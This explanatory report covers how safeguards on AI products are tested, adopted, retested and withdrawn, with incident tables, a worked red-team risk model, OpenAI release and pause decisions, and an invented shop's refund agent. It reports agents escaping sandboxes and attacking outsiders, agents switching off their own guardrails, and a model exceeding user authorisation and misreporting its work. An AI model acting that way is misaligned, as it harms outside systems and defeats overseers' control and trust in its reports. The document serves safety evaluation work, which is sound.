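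This check would not have caught the flaws that OpenAI's agents used, because the sandbox would have blocked an ordinary program from getting out. OpenAI needed people or models to attack the sandbox itself, with a second barrier and live monitoring in case the attackers missed a flaw.

Anthropic says it will monitor transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more rigorously. It also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. Outsiders have yet to confirm this claim, and METR was still investigating the incidents in October, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

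In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This result is reassuring but preliminary, and more developers and testing firms should run such scans whether or not they suspect a problem.

Agents can also interfere with safeguards outside hacking tests. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two agents had switched off a guardrail during routine coding work, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*.

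### What caused the failures and who found them

Planned trials can catch failures early. Before any customer could use Anthropic's browser agent, the company's tests showed that attacks on it often succeeded. Tessa's researchers could see its misplaced praise before NEDA relied on it for a helpline. But the failures in the table came to light only after the product was in use or after agents had reached real systems. Reuters planned its test carefully, but ran it after X had told the public that the limits were in place.

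| Cause | What failed | How it came to light | Earlier test that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed product | Tessa gave weight-loss advice after an upgrade | Members of the public tried it | Compare replies with the approved scripts, and repeat the trial's conversations after every change |
| Untested length or setting | ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations | OpenAI acknowledged it after people had used the product | Send the same message early and late in simulated conversations |
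| Announcement without verification | Grok continued to sexualise photographs of real people | Reporters tested the announced limits | Try forbidden and harmless edits on every version before the announcement |
| Wrong assumption about isolation | OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI later traced it to its own tests | Attack the sandbox before use, and rehearse the response to alerts |
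| Wrong assumption about isolation | Claude had internet access that its testers thought was closed | Anthropic searched old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure | Try to contact an outside address before each test |

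## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to adopt

A developer may know that its best testers needed 30 hours to get past a chatbot's filters, but not whether 30 hours would deter an attacker or how many attackers there are.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with Clymer and colleagues on a safety case that deals with this problem. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that if developers can set limits on measured safeguard strength, they can make release decisions that others can follow.

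### From hours of red teaming to an estimate of risk

In the safety case, the developer argues that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a limit the developer has set. The developer has to show that the assistant could cause that much harm only by helping novices along one known route, that the estimated risk from this route is below the limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

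The first input is *E*(*r*), the time it takes to get the assistant to answer *r* harmful requests. The developer calculates it by combining red-team records of how many harmful requests the assistant answered for each tester and how many hours that tester spent getting past the safeguards.

Experts estimate the other inputs. They judge how many people will attempt the attack each year, how long those people will persist, and how much damage a success would do. They also draw a "time-cost curve", which gives a person's chance of success after a given amount of work. They draw one curve for people with no assistant and one for people with an unguarded assistant. The yearly risk is then

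*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how common it is for people to spend that long. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries.

Safeguards enter the calculation by delaying people. Clymer and colleagues shift the curve for the unguarded assistant by the time lost to evasion:

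*p*(guarded) at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p*(unguarded) at time *r*/*Q*

*Q* is the number of requests a person makes per month, so *r*/*Q* is the time the work would take without safeguards. If the work takes one month with an unguarded assistant and the filters add two months, the person has the same chance of success after three months as they would have had after one month without the filters. The uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

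### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer worries about a type of cyberattack that costs its victims $10 million, and will accept at most $3 million a year in extra expected damage. Experts think 100 novices a year will attempt it, of whom 90 will give up after three months and 10 after a year.

With an unguarded assistant, nobody succeeds in the first month, and each further month adds one percentage point to the chance of success. The red team finds that with the guarded assistant, every month of useful work requires two more months of evading the guardrails. Three months with the guarded assistant are therefore equivalent to one month with the unguarded one, and a year is equivalent to four months.

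| | Chance of success, 90 people who stop after 3 months | Chance of success, 10 people who stop after 12 months | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 2% | 0.2 | $2 million |
| Unguarded assistant | 2% | 11% | 2.9 | $29 million |
| Guarded assistant | 0% | 3% | 0.3 | $3 million |

The uplift is $3 million minus $2 million, or $1 million, so the developer can release the assistant. Without safeguards, the uplift would have been $27 million.

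The developer can now change one input at a time to see which matters most:

| Change | Uplift a year |
|---|---|
| None | $1 million |
| 200 attempts instead of 100 | $2 million |
| $20 million of damage per success instead of $10 million | $2 million |
| 20 of the 100 people persist for a year instead of 10 | $2 million |
| Evasion costs one month per month of work instead of two | $7.5 million |

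Only the last change breaks the limit. When evasion takes two months, the 90 less patient people give up just as the assistant becomes useful to them. If it takes only one month, they get half a month further and some of them succeed. The jump is so large partly because the invented curve starts abruptly after one month. A smoother curve would give a smaller jump.

The developer can measure evasion time but not the number of attempts, and experts' estimates of that number could easily be off by more than a factor of two. With 1,000 attempts, the uplift would be $10 million.

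Google DeepMind has proposed misuse stress tests, in which a red team separate from the people who built the safeguards attacks them with extra advantages. If that team fails, ordinary attackers will probably fail too. But Google DeepMind's researchers admit that more research is needed to link the difficulty of evading safeguards to overall risk, so for now the company has to judge how much difficulty is enough. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, which compares the policies companies had in 2025, internal bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

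### Where the calculation can go wrong

A strong safeguard produces few failures to learn from. The final version of Anthropic's classifiers had only one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, and one discovery is too few to estimate the average evasion time to within a factor of two. In the worked example, an error of that size is enough to change the result from a pass to a clear failure.

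Clymer and colleagues respond by giving testers months to search and by continuing the search after release. They also suggest making variations of each jailbreak when jailbreaks are scarce, and giving these to different testers. Testing with variations shows more reliably how well the developer's repairs work, but not how often an attacker will discover a new jailbreak.

The expert guesses are harder to defend. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They advise choosing pessimistic figures, but warn that too much pessimism would burden companies with false alarms.

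The model assumes the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, so it leaves out people who try only because the assistant makes success look possible. Pessimistic figures can't correct for this omission. In the worked example, if the guarded assistant led to 50% more attempts, the uplift would rise from $1 million to $2.5 million.

Safeguards can also fail together. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would jointly miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% if the same attacks fooled both. Clymer and colleagues avoid one case of wrongly treating failures as unrelated by adding the time penalty for a banned account only when the tester's behaviour would have led to a ban. A jailbreak too subtle to attract attention adds no such delay. But the developer in their paper finds some of the jailbreaks it needs to fix through its output classifier, so an attack that fools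 the classifier may also go unfixed unless somebody reports it or posts it online.

New attacks will appear after release, when far more people can look for them. The developer in the safety case therefore gives itself a month to act if continued red teaming raises the estimated risk towards the limit. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets once they become cheap enough for a novice to buy. If it can't fix a weakness in time, it restricts access to the assistant.

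To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit because each attack took a long time to prepare. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes only days, a case they leave to future research. The plan also assumes that the developer can still restrict access, which it can't do with a model that people have downloaded.

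### Releasing one Astra and shelving the next

OpenAI bases its release decisions on judgement instead of a formula like this. Under its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. It decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold partly by "holistic judgment", so it can consider evidence that no formula covers. However, outsiders can't recalculate a judgement as they could the uplift in a safety case.

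OpenAI applied these rules to GPT-6 Astra. It delayed the model in August 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of hacking risks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The expanded monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

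OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and four days later declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. One of its tests used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the July attack on Hugging Face, with tempting targets planted in the surrounding systems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the planted targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

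However, an outside tester, AISI, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A model can therefore improve on a test based on the last incident but do worse on a different test, so a release decision should draw on both.

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. But it had improved at sticking with tasks when they became difficult, and Mint describes a trade-off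 between this persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi praised the decision to pull the model and argued that models were coming out too quickly anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented it as a normal product decision, made because the model would not have been good for users.

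The decision is good evidence that a poor internal result can stop a release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI uses a fixed pass mark, since Jain compared the model with its predecessor and gave no minimum score. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back an assistant that misreports its own work, so a model that customers like but whose safeguards fall short would be a harder test of its rules.

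### Safety cases before training continues

On the day OpenAI shelved the model, it also proposed rules for reinforcement learning, an earlier stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any of the company's most advanced models continues this training. It describes full safety cases, as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star".

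Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as "defensible" arguments, so somebody has to try to knock them down. OpenAI's guidelines give that job to a colleague of the training team. The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the process:

- A staff member outside the training team writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the safety case, and the team has to answer it.
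- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
- If staff discover a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, they start a plan to pause every affected run.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. Thezvi thinks the full list would be far better than current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One objection to relying on a list of risks is that it can omit the risk that matters. Thezvi would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, and would give vetoes to the board and technical staff. Having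 several vetoes offers less protection than it seems to if everyone who holds one is under the same pressure to finish the run.

OpenAI has since put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine claims about, for example, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers' intentions. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

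Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. These limits matter for a safety case because employees often know which assumptions are weak and may never have written down what they know.

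### Promising to pause

A company can also decide in advance what it will do if its safeguards are inadequate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' early policies and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment. Anthropic had promised to pause under such conditions, but it dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that a careful developer who stops alone falls behind.

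That reason has some merit, since a pause by one company doesn't make its competitors' models safer. But a promise that depends on competitors' behaviour lets every company wait for another to stop first. It is also weakest when competition is most intense, which is when a company is most tempted to accept poor evidence.

OpenAI later described the same difficulty in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. It says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether other developers followed comparable standards. It proposes shared capability thresholds that no developer may pass without demonstrating sufficient safeguards. It favours measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

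OpenAI left open who would enforce such thresholds. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies, and that outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published. A shared rule needs a measure that competitors trust, because each has a reason to report that its own model is still below the threshold.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that the decision had nothing to do with any security incident. The company therefore still delayed training after dropping its promise, but outsiders can no longer hold it to that commitment if it goes ahead with inadequate safeguards.

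### Which changes call for a new test

A decision to adopt a safeguard holds only for the system that people tested. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. The shop can do the same by listing, before launch, the changes that would cancel a result. These are its invented rules:

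| Change | Results the shop can no longer rely on | What it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or retrains the model | Everything about the agent's behaviour | Fixed test set, red teaming, shadow deployment and staged release |
| Staff edit the agent's instructions or the filter's threshold | False refusals and missed frauds | Fixed test set the same day, and a shadow deployment if any outcome gets worse |
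| The agent gets a new tool, such as changing delivery addresses | Red teaming | Attacks on the new tool, alone and combined with refunds |
| The shop opens to business customers or in another language | False refusals and the approvers' workload | Shadow deployment with the new customers |
| Somebody publishes a new attack | Red teaming | The new attack, adapted to the shop's agent |
| The shop changes the approval screen or cuts staff | Approvers' detection rate and speed | Planted requests in a busy week |

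Some test results still hold after a change. The payment lock is separate software, so a new model can't alter what the lock blocks, and the shop needs to retest it only if somebody changes the lock or gives the agent another way to pay. Identifying such cases keeps retesting manageable. If every edited sentence required a month of trials, staff would be tempted not to report their edits.

The rules also depend on the shop noticing the change. NEDA says it had no chance to notice when Cass upgraded its chatbot. The shop can have its software record the model's version with every conversation and stop the agent if the version is unfamiliar. Retesting on a fixed date catches changes that nobody recorded. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider, at least every six months, whether to update its safety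 reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new connections to other software increase the risk.

### Withdrawing a safeguard that has failed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, the model had failed in ways that the tests before deployment missed. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control before it restored limited access.

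The speed of a withdrawal depends on how long it takes to detect the problem, decide to stop, and carry out that decision. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet through a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. This is better evidence for the monitors than OpenAI's replay of the July incident, because OpenAI had already studied that incident.

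According to Mint, the training run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts covered this one, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a central switch that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The switch removes a possible delay at the end of the process, but it would have saved little time in September if staff had still taken two hours to decide. A drill should therefore measure the response time from the alert rather than from the moment somebody goes to use the switch. Clymer and colleagues also recommend practising the response before release.

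When the shop's fraud filter fails, the shop should withdraw the permission that the filter protected, by cutting the agent's refund limit from $100 to zero and sending every request to staff. Switching off only the filter would leave the agent paying refunds without a fraud check. One named person on each shift needs the authority to make these changes without asking a manager. Staff then search the logs for earlier frauds of the same kind and contact any honest customers the filter refused.

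After the repair, the shop repeats the failed test with new variations of the attack. If the agent passes, it goes back to serving 2% of customers, even if it was serving all of them when the filter failed.
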